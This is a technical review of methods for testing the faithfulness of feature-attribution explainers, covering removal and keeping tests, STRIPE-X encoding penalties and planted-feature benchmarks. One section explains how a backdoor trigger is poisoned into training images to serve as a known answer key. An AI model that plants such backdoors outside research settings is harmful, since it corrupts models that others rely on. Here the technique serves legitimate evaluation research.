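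The second model depends on the explainer, so some of the retraining that EVAL-X eliminated is needed again. Puli and colleagues describe an alternative with one generative model for all explainers, but their experiments use the explainer-dependent one.

For a test on images, they built pictures from four patches. The two on the left showed a colour, and the two on the right each showed a dog or a cat. If the colour was blue, the label came from the upper animal, and if it was red, from the lower one. They compared a correct explanation, a fixed one and three that encode. Higher scores are better in every column:

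| What the explainer selects | ROAR | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| The colour and the animal it points to | 0.69 | −0.34 | −0.38 |
| Always the lower animal | 0.59 | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| Upper or lower colour patch, depending on the label | 0.51 | −0.69 | −5.95 |
| The patch that best fits the full prediction | 0.69 | −0.41 | −1.30 |
| The animal the colour points to, without the colour | 0.69 | −0.41 | −0.87 |

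ROAR gives two encoding explanations the same score as the correct explanation. EVAL-X ranks the correct explanation first but ranks two encoding explanations above the fixed one. Only STRIPE-X scores all three encoding explanations below −0.69. When restricted to one patch, REAL-X made the selection shown in the last row for every picture.

In the table, STRIPE-X also ranks an explainer that always selects the lower animal, even when the label came from the upper one, above one that always selects the right animal but hides the reason. This follows from strong detection, which would rank even an explainer that always selected pure noise above any encoding one. It seems better to use the threshold only to flag encoding, and to rank the explainers that pass it by their EVAL-X scores.

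Puli and colleagues then applied STRIPE-X to Llama 3's word selections, most of which left out the sentence that determined which adjective described the film. The score was −2.78, far below the threshold of −0.69. They had prompted the model to select all the words it had looked at but also to select as few as possible, which may have encouraged the omission.

The penalty weight was 20 in all these experiments. Puli and colleagues chose it by hand because it separated explanations they already knew to be encoding from ones they knew were not. The exact value matters little for Llama 3. The EVAL-X part of its score was −0.497 and the ENCODE-METER was 0.114, so any weight above about 1.7 would have put the total below the threshold.

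In other cases, the choice of the weight α could determine whether STRIPE-X flags an explanation as encoding. By the theorem, a large enough α exists for each encoding explanation, but no single α is guaranteed to work for all of them. With two equally common classes, a weight of 20 is guaranteed to detect only explanations whose ENCODE-METER exceeds about 0.035. A larger weight would detect subtler cases but would also magnify estimation errors. The correct explanation of the dog and cat pictures should have had a penalty of zero, but such an error lowered its score by 0.04 points. If its ENCODE-METER had been estimated at 0.018 instead of about 0.002, STRIPE-X would have flagged it as encoding.

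The experiments also involved very few distinct selections. The pictures had only four patches. For Llama 3, Puli and colleagues kept only the five most common selections, which covered 8,136 of 10,000 reviews. An explainer that selects pixels freely may make a different selection for almost every image. The second model would then have very few examples of each selection to learn from, so STRIPE-X is better suited to explanations made of a few large parts.

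### One model for every subset

EVAL-X takes less computation than retraining for each explainer, but its single model has a much harder task. An image of 784 pixels has 2^784 subsets, and training covers only a tiny fraction of them and not every size. When each pixel has an even chance of being kept, the number kept is nearly always between 350 and 434. The evaluator model that scored L2X's one-pixel selections had almost certainly never trained on an image with fewer than 300 visible pixels.

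So distribution shift, which retraining was meant to remove, returns when the explanation is short. L2X would score badly even without this shift, because one pixel can't distinguish ten digits however well the evaluator model is trained. But the shift could explain part of INVASE's fall to 50.3%, and it is a reason to distrust EVAL-X comparisons between explainers that select very different numbers of features.

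The remedy is to vary the share of hidden features. In theory, any random masking works if every subset can appear and the choice is independent of the input. *Conformal Prediction Sets Quantify Information Gain* (2026), which uses predictions from arbitrary subsets to select features, draws a new masking rate between 0 and 1 for each example. Every number of visible features is then equally likely, so a 784-pixel image would have exactly one visible pixel in about one of every 785 examples. The paper also hides everything in an extra 5% of cases and shows everything in an extra 15%. It doubles the limit on training time compared with its ordinary models, a rough indication of how much harder the task is to learn.

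When there are few features, a tester can check the evaluator model by training a separate model for each subset. Jethani and colleagues did this in the original study for artificial data sets with 11 features, and therefore 2,048 subsets. They scored the explainers by AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. EVAL-X's scores were always lower than those from the separate models, by at most 0.027. REAL-X came first every time, and they describe the trend among explainers as unchanged. But the order of L2X and INVASE changed on the first data set. EVAL-X gave them 0.742 and 0.740, while the separate models gave them 0.759 and 0.767.

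Larger errors could make a worthless explanation look perfect. Puli and colleagues give an example with two coin tosses and two noise features, where the label is 1 if exactly one coin shows heads. Suppose the evaluator model always outputs 1 when given only the first noise feature and 0 when given only the second. An explainer that selects the first noise feature when the label is 1, and the second when it is 0, gets the best possible score without revealing either coin. Hsia and colleagues exploited real errors of this kind when they searched for single words that produced a desired answer.

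REAL-X depends on the same type of model and has had mixed results since 2021. In Jethani and colleagues' comparison of ten explainers, it had the highest score on heart traces, though its lead over the next explainer was within the margin of error. It came ninth on photographs of the retina, and on hospital discharge notes it failed to train at any of the five penalty settings they tried.

*Hide&Seek*, which introduces a competing explainer, tested REAL-X on the records of 30,000 credit-card holders. The features were highly correlated, since they included bills and payments from consecutive months, and the labels came from six known formulas. REAL-X identified the relevant features less well than the new explainer on all six tasks, and less well than INVASE on five, even though INVASE is prone to encoding. The paper argues that a separately trained predictor must handle too many subsets.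 That can't be the whole explanation, because on two of the tasks REAL-X predicted the label better than INVASE but still selected worse features. When last month's bill is close to this month's, a selector can use either one to predict the label, but only one counts as correct.

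## Checking the tests where the right answer is known

When two tests disagree about an explainer on ordinary data, the disagreement doesn't show which test is wrong. On a small enough data set with a known rule, we can work out by hand the result each test should give. Hooker and colleagues and Madsen and colleagues checked their removal tests on artificial data, but neither group included an explainer that encodes the answer in its choice of features. Puli and colleagues used a data set that allows such explainers and is simple enough to solve completely.

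### Five bits and four explainers

The data set adds two noise bits, d and e, to the earlier three-feature example. Each of the five bits is a fair coin toss. The label copies a if c is 1 and b if c is 0, and the copy is correct 90% of the time.

Four explainers select bits from each input:

- The complete explainer selects c and whichever bit the label copies.
- The partial explainer selects the copied bit but never c.
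- The fixed explainer always selects a.
- The coded explainer selects d when the label is probably 1, and e when it is probably 0.

The complete explainer gives the right answer. The partial one encodes by omission, and the coded one encodes by position. The fixed one doesn't encode, but it is uninformative for half the inputs.

Suppose first that the tester blanks out the selected bits and trains an ideal evaluator model on the rest. Under the complete and partial explainers, the copied bit is gone and nothing else predicts the label, so accuracy is 50%. Under the fixed explainer, the evaluator model still has b and c. It is right 90% of the time when the label copies b and 50% of the time when it copies a, so its overall accuracy is 70%. The coded explainer removes only noise, so accuracy stays at 90%.

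If the tester keeps the selected bits instead, the complete and partial explainers' selections both give 90%. The partial explainer's selection does this because the choice of a or b reveals c. If the selected bit were always a, it would match the label only 70% of the time. The coded explainer's selection also gives 90%, because a visible d means "probably 1" whatever its value.

Shown only a, a random-subset evaluator can't infer c, so it gives the matching label a probability of 70%. Its guess is nevertheless right 90% of the time under the partial explainer, which shows a only when the label copies it. The log scores, in nats, are:

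- complete: 0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1 = −0.33
- partial: 0.9 ln 0.7 + 0.1 ln 0.3 = −0.44
- fixed: 0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.3 ln 0.3 = −0.61
- coded: ln 0.5 = −0.69

STRIPE-X subtracts a penalty for what the explainer's choice itself reveals about the label. For the partial explainer, someone who knows a has 0.611 nats of uncertainty about the label. If they also learn whether the explainer selected a, they can infer c. Their uncertainty is then 0.325 nats if c is 1 and 0.693 if c is 0, an average of 0.509. The choice therefore reveals 0.102 nats. With a weight of 20, the penalty is 2.03 and the score is about −2.5. For the coded explainer, the choice reveals 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368 nats, so the penalty is 7.36. The other two explainers have no penalty.

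| Test | Complete | Partial | Fixed | Coded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove and retrain, accuracy (lower is better) | 50% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| Keep and retrain, accuracy | 90% | 90% | 70% | 90% |
| Classifier trained on the mask alone, accuracy | 50% | 50% | 50% | 90% |
| Random-subset evaluator, accuracy | 90% | 90% | 70% | 50% |
| Random-subset evaluator, log score | −0.33 | −0.44 | −0.61 | −0.69 |
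| STRIPE-X, weight 20 | −0.33 | −2.5 | −0.61 | −8.1 |

### Reading the table

The removal test gives the complete and partial explainers the same score, although only the complete one shows that c matters. The keeping test is worse, since it doesn't distinguish either of them from an explainer that shows only noise, and it ranks that explainer above the fixed one. Running both tests exposes the coded explainer, because its selection appears sufficient for predicting the label yet removing it doesn't make the predictions worse, but the partial explainer passes both tests.

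A classifier trained on the mask alone also detects the coded explainer but misses the partial one. Its accuracy is also only 50% for the complete explainer, so a low score on this check doesn't distinguish a good explanation from one that conceals something.

The random-subset evaluator ranks the coded explainer last on both accuracy and log score. Its log score distinguishes the complete explainer from the partial one, but its accuracy doesn't. A tester comparing only the partial and fixed explainers would still find that the partial one, which encodes, scores higher. STRIPE-X reverses that order when its weight exceeds about 1.7, and the partial explainer's score falls below the warning threshold of −0.69 when the weight exceeds about 2.5.

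The tester can also hide the mask by replacing the unselected bits with fresh coin tosses instead of blanks. Keep-and-retrain accuracy is then 90% for the complete explainer, 70% for the partial and fixed ones, and 50% for the coded one. The partial explainer loses 20 points because the evaluator model now receives both an a and a b, with no way to identify the real one. Its accuracy is 90% when they agree and 50% when they differ. Hiding the mask well therefore improves the keeping test considerably, although removal scores don't change. It works this well only because the bits are independent, so a perfect fill is easy. A cleverer code could still leak the label, for example by selecting a noise bit that happens to match the likely label.

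All these figures assume an ideal evaluator model, so a tester can also use the data set to check a real one. Before using a test on anything important, they can run the four explainers through it and compare the results with the table. A large gap would point to a programming error or an evaluator model that hasn't trained for long enough. In their simulation, Puli and colleagues estimated log scores of about −0.4 for the partial explainer and −0.6 for the fixed one, close to the exact values. All their simulated experiments took around ten minutes on an ordinary processor.

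However, the answer key describes the data, and it describes a model only if that model has learned the rule exactly. If the tester trains the evaluator model on such a model's predictions instead of the noisy labels, every 90% in the accuracy rows becomes 100%, every 70% becomes 75%, and the explainers tie in the same places.

### Making a trained model use a planted feature

In one experiment in *AttributionLab*, a network was supposed to use objects at both the centre and the edge of each picture, but it reached 100% training accuracy using only the ones at the edge. A benchmark that treated both as the right answer would have marked down an explainer for correctly ignoring the centre.

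Researchers still rely on accuracy for this purpose. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) places circles, squares and triangles, some filled and some empty, over crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* books. It treats the shape as the correct explanation, partly because the models were right about 99% of the time. Since the backgrounds are uninformative, that accuracy shows that the models used the shapes, but not that they used all of each shape, because corners may be enough to identify a square. An explanation that marks pixels just outside the shape as important isn't always wrong either, because a network may need those pixels to find the outline. Similarly, the linear model in Hooker and colleagues' artificial data needed its "uninformative" features to cancel a disturbance.

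In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) force a model to use a planted feature by making the other features less useful. In their running example, the tester keeps each X-ray's original label with probability r and flips it otherwise, then adds a watermark according to the new label. A model that ignores the watermark then has an expected accuracy of at most r or 1 − r, whichever is larger. When r is 0.5, the medical content of the X-ray doesn't help predict the label, and only the watermark can raise expected accuracy above 50%. On 200 test images, a model that ignored the watermark would have about a 0.3% chance of reaching 60% accuracy by luck.

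The right answer must include every place where the planted feature could have been. Suppose positive images have a watermark at the top and negative ones have it at the bottom. A model can recognize a negative image by the lack of a watermark at the top, so an explainer that highlights the empty top edge may be correct. Zhou and colleagues therefore count importance anywhere in the combined region.

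Zhou and colleagues criticize earlier benchmarks for skipping these precautions. One used pictures of dogs and birds in which the background matched the animal, and assumed that the model used the background. Zhou and colleagues found that a model trained on those pictures did well with the animal alone, the background alone or both, so that assumption was unjustified. They make a similar objection to *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang, 2019), that a model doesn't have to use a feature just because it is correlated with the label. That benchmark compares pairs of models and pairs of inputs in which a feature should matter more in one than in the other, and it found some explainers more likely than others to exaggerate a feature's importance.

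### How explainers did on planted features

Zhou and colleagues trained 100 ResNet-34 networks to distinguish pairs of similar bird species. They set r to 0.5 and planted one of five changes in the positive images: a blur, a brightness change, a hue shift, pixel noise or a watermark. About 70 of the networks exceeded 95% accuracy, and those must have relied almost entirely on the changed region. Nearly all the importance should therefore have fallen inside that region, but none of the five explainers managed this consistently. SHAP did best, placing an average of 69% of the importance in regions that covered 40% of the image, where random scores would have placed 40%.

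The explainers often marked a watermark when it was present but did worse on images where its absence was the evidence. A network must have been relying more on the planted region as its accuracy rose during training, but most of the explainers did not assign that region more importance.

The results for text were more extreme. Zhou and colleagues gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in positive reviews and to "a" in negative ones. The network was over 97% accurate. Its attention weights set how much each word contributes to its summary of the review, and people sometimes read them as explanations. Articles received 8.6% of the total attention weight and made up 7.9% of the words.

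Zhou and colleagues also tested two models in which, as in L2X, a selector passes a few words to a classifier. Both selectors picked the articles almost perfectly at most settings. The researchers then made the articles informative in only one half of each review and unrelated to the label in the other. One of the selectors missed some informative articles and included some useless ones. Classification accuracy from the selected words remained above 97%, so a score based on keeping only those words would not have revealed the problem.

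In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) plant words without spoiling the original task. They add 20% more texts to a set of film reviews or online comments. The added texts are copies of real ones with invented words inserted, and those words determine their labels. In the simplest version, a single word determines the label. In another, that word matters only if a second word is also present, and in a third, the order of two words determines the label.

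Two checks on new texts with planted words show whether the answer key is valid. Models trained on the enlarged data should be almost perfect, and they were right at least 99.7% of the time. Models trained on the original data should do no better than guessing, and they were right 50% of the time.

Bastings and colleagues then counted how many of the planted words each explainer ranked at the top. For the language model BERT, ranking words by the size of their gradient found between 87% and 100% of them. For an LSTM, the same method found only about half in all six tests with two-word rules. Multiplying the gradient by the input found every single-word shortcut in the LSTM but only 29% to 59% of the planted words in BERT. These figures come from one trained model per setting, but the differences are large. A planted-feature test on one type of network is therefore poor evidence about another,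 and success with a one-word rule doesn't guarantee success with a two-word rule. An explainer that finds the word indicating the class, but misses the second word that must be present for the first to count, has the same gap as the partial explainer in the five-bit example.

### A backdoor as the answer key

Yang and colleagues plant features with a backdoor attack, a technique from computer security. The attacker adds a trigger, such as a faint watermark, to some training images and relabels those images as one target class. The trained model classifies clean images normally but outputs the target class whenever an image contains the trigger. The tester knows where the trigger is and has the clean original of every altered image.

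To score an explainer, the tester uses it to explain the target class on an image with the trigger, then replaces the highest-ranked pixels with those from the clean original. If the explainer has found the trigger, this restores the original image and the attack fails. One score is the share of images on which the attack still succeeds, where lower is better. Another, trigger recall, is the share of the trigger's pixels that the explainer ranked at the top. A third checks whether support has moved from the target class back to the true class, because an explainer could find pixels that disrupt the target class without finding the trigger.

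This design avoids several of the problems with retraining. The same model produces the explanations and the scores, and it never trains on an explainer's masks, so it can't learn a code from them. The fill is real pixels from the same image. A correct explainer would probably do badly with a grey fill and retraining, because a grey patch would cover the trigger in every poisoned image and the evaluator model could learn the patch as a new trigger.

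Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark doesn't remove distribution shift entirely, because an image with half a trigger is unlike anything in the training data. They argue that the effect is slight because the trigger changes the image less than the ordinary variations that the model tolerates. This is plausible for an invisible trigger but less so for the watermark in their main experiments, which they blended in at 50% visibility. Trigger recall avoids the problem because it needs no altered images, but it measures only overlap with the trigger.

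Yang and colleagues tested nine explainers on CIFAR-10, traffic signs and ImageNet. Methods that score individual pixels generally beat those that enlarge a coarse map from inside the network, such as Grad-CAM. Methods based on plain gradients tended to score highest, while integrated gradients and its relatives were more consistent across data sets. All nine were better at weakening the target class than at restoring the true one. Results also depended on settings; gradient methods, for example, did better when the tester ignored the sign of the scores. They left out LIME and SHAP because they doubted the two methods' reliability and because both need a lot of computation, so the benchmark can't confirm SHAP's lead in Zhou and colleagues' study.

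### Why a planted feature needs a control model

An explainer may highlight a watermark because the model uses it or because it stands out. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, separated these possibilities with pictures of cats and dogs. They trained some networks on data in which 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark, some on data in which half of each class had one, and some on data with no watermarks. The first group used the watermark to classify the pictures, since their AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when it no longer helped predict the class.

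All five explainers gave the watermarked area about twice the average importance, whichever group the network belonged to. The presence of a watermark in the image accounted for between 45% and 67% of the variation in this measure, while whether the watermark had been informative or merely common in training accounted for only 2% to 3%. Someone who ran a benchmark on only the first group of networks would have concluded that the explainers had detected the shortcut.

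Clark and colleagues conclude that the explainers mainly respond to conspicuous parts of the image. Part of their evidence has another explanation, because the watermark did affect the networks' outputs. Networks trained without watermarks did slightly worse on images that had one, so an explainer that marked the watermark wasn't necessarily wrong about the model. A further experiment gives stronger evidence. The researchers reversed the number scale for brightness, so that dark pixels had high values, and trained new networks, which performed about as well. Three of the five explainers now mostly gave the watermarked area less importance than the same area without a watermark, although the pictures looked the same as before.

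The backdoor results fit this account less well, since Yang and colleagues found that making triggers more visible did not increase trigger recall. The studies used different explainers and different measures, so the effect of visibility probably depends on both. In either case, a tester should also run the explainer on the same images with a control model for which the planted feature was uninformative, and credit the explainer only for the difference between the two results. An edge filter can also serve as a control and takes less compute.

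### How far a planted feature resembles a natural one

The more certain the right answer is, the less the test resembles ordinary use. The answer is most certain in *AttributionLab*, which uses networks designed by hand. The main network counts the pixels of certain colours and outputs the most common colour, so every pixel in a coloured patch matters equally. *AttributionLab* also adds a circuit that responds erratically to any unfamiliar colour, as a trained network might. With this circuit, deletion tests became unreliable. An explainer that succeeds on such a network may still fail on others, but failure shows that it isn't faithful to every model of that type.

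Zhou and colleagues' method is closer to practice, but the right answer becomes less certain as the test becomes more realistic. When r is 0.5, the model has to use the planted feature and the rest of the image is useless, which is never true of real photographs. As r rises, the original features become useful again, and the model can rely on both them and the planted one. Under the Shapley rule for sharing credit, the planted feature of a near-perfect model should get at least 1.5 − r of the total. That is 100% when r is 0.5, but when r is 1, any share from 50% up is acceptable.

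Some natural features look like planted ones. Bastings and colleagues cite film-review classifiers that learned to ignore most of the text when it contained a rating such as "3 out of 10". A planted rating or hospital timestamp is a realistic test of whether an explanation method can find such shortcuts, and Zhou and colleagues recommend running one before explaining the real model. They describe their own planted features as artefacts and suggest that generative models could produce more natural ones.

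For most classes, the evidence appears in more than one part of the image. A bird's species shows in its beak, plumage and outline, and any of these may be enough. A planted watermark appears only once, so a removal test can do well on the watermark and still fail on the bird. To include duplicated evidence in the test, a tester can plant the same signal in two places, then cover each in turn to find out which one the model uses.

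## Remove or keep, retrain or fine-tune

A retraining test can either remove the top-ranked features or keep only those. The choice matters because the two tests can rank the same explainers in opposite orders, even though Sarpong and Commey describe keep-and-retrain as the dual of ROAR. The tester also has to decide how much of the explained model to retrain, from a single layer to every weight.

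### Why evidence survives removal

In the fever example, a faithful explainer scored badly because the evaluator model switched to the thermometer that the explained model ignored. Cai and colleagues point out that ROAR rewards an explainer for finding *all* the features relevant to the task, not just those the model used. A duplicated feature, such as the second thermometer, is one source of residual information. A poorly trained model causes the same problem, because retraining can pick up evidence that the original model overlooked.

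Cai and colleagues focus on another source of residual information, which they call the sign issue. Many explainers give negative scores to features that count against the class. ROAR removes the features with the highest scores first, so it removes those with negative scores last.

Suppose 100 photographs contain a wheel, and 40 of them show bicycles and 60 show motorcycles. A wheel is better evidence for a motorcycle, so the explainer gives it a positive score in the motorcycle pictures and a negative score in the bicycle pictures. When the tester removes the top-ranked features, the wheels disappear from all 60 motorcycles but stay on the 40 bicycles. A picture with a wheel had a 40% chance of showing a bicycle before removal, but now it always shows one. The retrained model can learn that rule, which lowers the explainer's test score even though it described every picture correctly.

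Cai and colleagues express this as a theorem, in which removal raises the shared feature's mutual information with the disadvantaged class. Suppose these 100 pictures belong to a collection of ten classes with 100 pictures each, and no other picture contains a wheel. The wheel's information about whether a picture shows a bicycle rises from 0.05 to 0.15 bits. Its information about all ten classes falls from 0.27 to 0.15 bits, because it no longer indicates motorcycles. Removal therefore destroys some of the wheel's evidence, but deleting the wheel from both classes would have destroyed all of it.

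The rise doesn't always happen, because the proof uses an approximation that works only when few pictures lose the feature. For example, if three classes are equally common and a wheel appears in every motorcycle picture but only 5% of bicycle pictures, the wheel's information about bicycles falls from 0.17 to 0.03 bits.

Negative scores can even fall on the object itself. In two of Cai and colleagues' illustrations, the negative pixels of a handwritten 7 form a 1, and those of a 9 form a 4. One cause is that classifiers turn raw scores into probabilities that add up to 100%. Suppose that bicycle, motorcycle and boat start with equal raw scores, and that a wheel adds 1 to the bicycle's score, 2 to the motorcycle's and nothing to the boat's. The bicycle's raw score rises, but its probability falls from 33% to 24%, so an accurate explanation of that probability has to give the wheel a negative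 score. Explaining the raw score instead would avoid the negative score in this example.

Madsen and colleagues had already described a similar leak in text, where a word is removed from the reviews of one class but stays in those of the other. Their recursive test partly fixes this. Once a word remains only in negative reviews, it becomes evidence for the negative class, so a faithful explainer should rank it high and the next round should mask it. They argue that such leaks can make an explainer look less faithful than it is in a removal test, but never more faithful.

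### Removing by size, or keeping

The simplest remedy is to remove the features whose scores have the largest absolute values. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) removes features in order of their positive scores to find which ones raised the model's output, but ranks them by absolute value to find which ones matter for accuracy. Standard ROAR measures accuracy, so ranking by absolute value suits it better.

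Cai and colleagues compared removal by signed score, removal by size, and keeping, with 90% of the features deleted each time. They illustrate the comparison with integrated gradients. Keeping gave an accuracy over 20% higher than removal by signed score, and removal by size gave the lowest accuracy of the three, 6% below random removal. In their detailed results on three image collections, keeping led signed removal by less, at 2, 4 and 11 percentage points:

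| Ranking | Digits, removed | Digits, kept | CIFAR-10, removed | CIFAR-10, kept | STL-10, removed | STL-10, kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 78.6% | 78.6% | 63.3% | 63.3% | 60.2% | 60.2% |
| Plain gradients | 88.9% | 94.4% | 74.1% | 72.6% | 62.2% | 60.4% |
| SmoothGrad | 89.3% | 97.3% | 84.2% | 83.5% | 65.9% | 62.7% |
| Integrated gradients | 97.0% | 99.0% | 79.5% | 83.9% | 60.7% | 72.0% |

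The models in the "removed" columns of the table trained on only the lowest-ranked tenth of the pixels, and those in the "kept" columns on only the highest-ranked tenth. A good explainer should therefore have a low number under "removed" and a high one under "kept". No explainer beat removing pixels at random, but all of them did at least as well as keeping pixels at random.

Cai and colleagues suggest comparing the two columns, since the pixels that an effective explainer ranks highest should give higher accuracy than those it ranks lowest. Integrated gradients passes this check on all three datasets. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad fail on CIFAR-10 and STL-10, where their lowest-ranked pixels gave slightly higher accuracy.

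The older results of Hooker and colleagues partly support the sign explanation. Squaring a map's scores has the same effect as ranking them by size, and it did slightly better than random removal. The gain for guided backpropagation was 8.4 points at 90% removal, far less than the gain from squared SmoothGrad, so the sign of the scores can't be the only problem. Mask leakage may also be a problem, particularly for SmoothGrad on CIFAR-10, where accuracy was above 80% whether the tester removed the top pixels or kept them.

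Hooker and colleagues also ran keep-and-retrain, and called it "a poor discriminator between estimators" because the scores were so close together. Cai and colleagues object that this judgement compares unlike things. Removal seemed to separate the explainers well because some of them, such as squared SmoothGrad, discard the sign and others don't. The ImageNet results bear this out. In both columns below, 10% of the pixels remain:

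| Ranking | Top 90% removed | Top 10% kept |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 63.53% | 63.60% |
| Plain gradients | 66.75% | 67.63% |
| Integrated gradients | 68.20% | 70.38% |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.38% | 71.03% |
| Squared SmoothGrad (gradients) | 11.09% | 63.25% |

The three basic explainers span 3.6 points under removal and 3.4 under keeping, so removal separates them only slightly better. The two tests rank them in opposite orders, with plain gradients best under removal and worst under keeping. The order also reverses on the bird and food photographs, although two of the explainers nearly tie on the birds. Squared SmoothGrad is far ahead under removal, but keeping its top 10% of pixels works no better than keeping a random 10%.

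*Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* combines the remove and keep tests in one number, DiffROAR. The tester trains one model on the top-ranked k% of the features and another on the bottom-ranked k%, then subtracts the second accuracy from the first. A random ranking scores zero on average, and a negative score means that the bottom features are more useful than the top ones. The paper ranks pixels by gradient magnitude, so negative attributions can't remain after removal in the way that Cai and colleagues describe.

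Keep-and-retrain avoids residual information because the new model never receives the features that the explainer ranked low. But encoding raises an explainer's score, so a high score is weak evidence for an explainer trained to select predictive features.

### Keeping passages of text

A well-known keeping method for text, FRESH, began as a way to build classifiers. Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, describe three steps:

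1. Train a classifier on whole texts and use it to give every word an importance score, for example from its attention weights or gradients.
2. Keep the top-scoring words, or the continuous passage with the highest total score, up to a fixed share of the text.
3. Train a new classifier on these snippets and test it on snippets too.

The snippet is a faithful explanation of the new classifier in the sense that the classifier had no other text to use. This guarantee doesn't extend to the original classifier, and Jain and colleagues say that the importance scores need not be faithful to it. They also acknowledge that FRESH can't show why it selected a particular snippet or how the new classifier uses it.

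The snippets often kept most of the useful evidence. On film reviews, a classifier given 30% of each text reached an F1 score (a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1) of 0.94, against 0.95 with the full text. On single sentences from reviews, a classifier given 20% of the words reached 0.81, against 0.90 with the full sentence.

High scores like these need a random baseline, which the main comparison of classifiers lacks. Jain and colleagues included one when they asked people to label 100 reviews from the snippets alone. People were right 92% of the time with passages chosen by FRESH and 84% of the time with random passages of the same length. On a reading task with true-or-false answers, they were right 69% and 65% of the time. The new classifier scored 0.67 on that task with a fifth of the text and 0.68 with all of it, but the full-text score was already so low that it had little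 room to fall.

Jain and colleagues make clear that the new classifier in FRESH trains and runs on the words the explainer selected. Puli and colleagues instead describe FRESH as predicting the label from the words the explainer did *not* select, and they prove that this test can give its best possible score to an explanation that encodes. Their proof therefore concerns a different test, but its conclusion still holds for the real one. In the example where the label copies A or B depending on C, the explainer that hides C always shows the bit that the label copies. FRESH drops the other bits instead of blanking them out, so the new model's input doesn't indicate whether the bit is A or B. Either way, the bit matches the label 90% of the time, so the model can predict the label as accurately as it could from the whole input.

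Dropping the unselected features defeats a code that relies only on position. In text, however, the words can also serve as the code. An explainer that kept "the" from positive reviews and "and" from negative ones would get a nearly perfect score. FRESH gives the explainer no incentive to do this, since it doesn't train the explainer on the new classifier's results. But a tester who uses FRESH to score a learned selector doesn't have that protection.

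### How much of the model to retrain

Cai and colleagues propose two keeping tests that stay closer to the explained model than full retraining does. KAFT (keep and fine-tune) starts from the model's weights and adjusts all of them on a fifth of the training images. KAFT-C adjusts only the last layer, using a tenth of the images. The earlier layers of an image network turn the picture into a list of learned features, and the last layer weighs those features to score each class. KAFT-C therefore relearns how the features are weighed and leaves how they are computed unchanged.

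With the top 10% of the pixels kept, the results were:

| What the tester trains | CIFAR-10, random pixels | CIFAR-10, integrated gradients | STL-10, random pixels | STL-10, integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network, from scratch | 63.3% | 83.9% | 60.2% | 72.0% |
| Whole network, fine-tuned | 42.2% | 70.0% | 33.9% | 42.6% |
| Last layer only | 19.1% | 31.6% | 15.3% | 36.3% |

The random columns show how much distribution shift remains. Given a random tenth of the pixels in CIFAR-10 images, a newly trained network is right 63% of the time, but KAFT-C is right only 19% of the time. Some of the difference comes from training on fewer images. Much of the rest is probably because the frozen layers never learned to process images with most of their pixels missing. KAFT-C is therefore closer to an ordinary deletion test than its name suggests, and a low score doesn't show that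 the kept pixels lack evidence.

Retraining only the last layer limits how far the new model can switch to evidence that the explained model ignored. If the frozen layers never learned to detect a feature, the retrained layer can't use it. For this reason, Cai and colleagues also use last-layer training for removal by size. It worked on the handwritten digits, where removing the pixels chosen by integrated gradients left 11% accuracy and random removal left 33%. It failed on CIFAR-10, where removing the pixels chosen by any of the three explainers left 19.7% to 20.3% accuracy, slightly more than the 19.1% for random removal.

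Freezing the earlier layers doesn't rule out a code in the mask either, because the last layer still trains on the explainer's masks and the frozen layers may respond to the outline of a removed region.

Cai and colleagues say that KAFT-C is 100 times faster than full keep-and-retrain. This follows from using 10% of the images for 10% of the training passes. In their small experiments they always used ten passes, against 30, 80 and 300 for full retraining, so the number of image passes fell about 30-fold for the digits, 80-fold for CIFAR-10 and 300-fold for STL-10. The number of explanations falls much less. For CIFAR-10, a tester who explains a tenth of the 50,000 training images and all 10,000 test images needs 15,000 explanations instead of 60,000, and generating them may be most of the work if the explainer is slow.

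In F-Fidelity, Zheng and colleagues fine-tune one copy of the explained model on inputs with random parts removed, instead of on inputs masked by an explainer. All the copy's weights can change, so it may move further from the original than a model with only a new last layer.

They also limit the damage at test time by deleting only a random part of the explanation, and never more of the input than was removed during fine-tuning. If fine-tuning removed up to 10% of each image and the explanation covers 30%, the tester deletes at most a random third of the explanation. The copy has then been trained on this amount of damage, although the missing pixels still cluster in the regions the explainer selected. The limit makes duplicated evidence a bigger problem, because an object with a third of its pixels missing is usually easy to recognize.

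The tester still has to decide how many features count as the explanation. Zheng and colleagues prove that, under idealized assumptions, the F-Fidelity removal score rises as the assumed explanation grows, until the explanation includes all the most influential features. The score falls once the explanation becomes much larger. The peak can therefore indicate how many features matter, if the explainer ranks them correctly.

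In *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, Madsen and colleagues avoid training a second model by masking words while training the first. They report that this did not reduce RoBERTa's performance on any of 16 data sets. They also search directly for explanations that score well on the resulting test. Those explanations need a different test, since they were chosen for their high scores on this one. Rong and colleagues skip retraining even for existing models, arguing that with a less visible fill, explainers rank in much the same order with or without it.

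### Checking a test against an expected ranking

Cai and colleagues compared versions of the test by checking which ones ranked three explainers in the order they expected. They expected integrated gradients to come first because it compares the input with an explicit reference for "nothing there", SmoothGrad to come second because it averages out noise, and plain gradients to come last. The keeping tests produced this order on all three small datasets and ROAR did not. They take this as evidence that the keeping tests work better.

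This argument is circular. People need such tests because we don't know from theory which explainer is most faithful, so agreement with the theory can't show that a test is right. The digit result also has a simpler explanation. Integrated gradients multiplies each pixel's score by the pixel's difference from the reference, so with a black reference every black background pixel scores zero, and the top tenth of pixels are mostly pen strokes. Ranking pixels by brightness would do much the same without using the model, but the experiment included no such control.

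The expected order did not hold in the larger experiments. Cai and colleagues applied the last-layer tests to two ImageNet classifiers, a ResNet-50 and a Swin transformer. With 10% of the pixels kept, integrated gradients reached 24.7% accuracy on the ResNet and random selection reached 13.0%. On Swin, the figures were 9.9% and 8.0%, while SmoothGrad reached 27.3%. When they instead removed half of the pixels for Swin, ranked by size of score, integrated gradients did worse than random removal because it left accuracy higher, at 48.0% compared with 45.4%.

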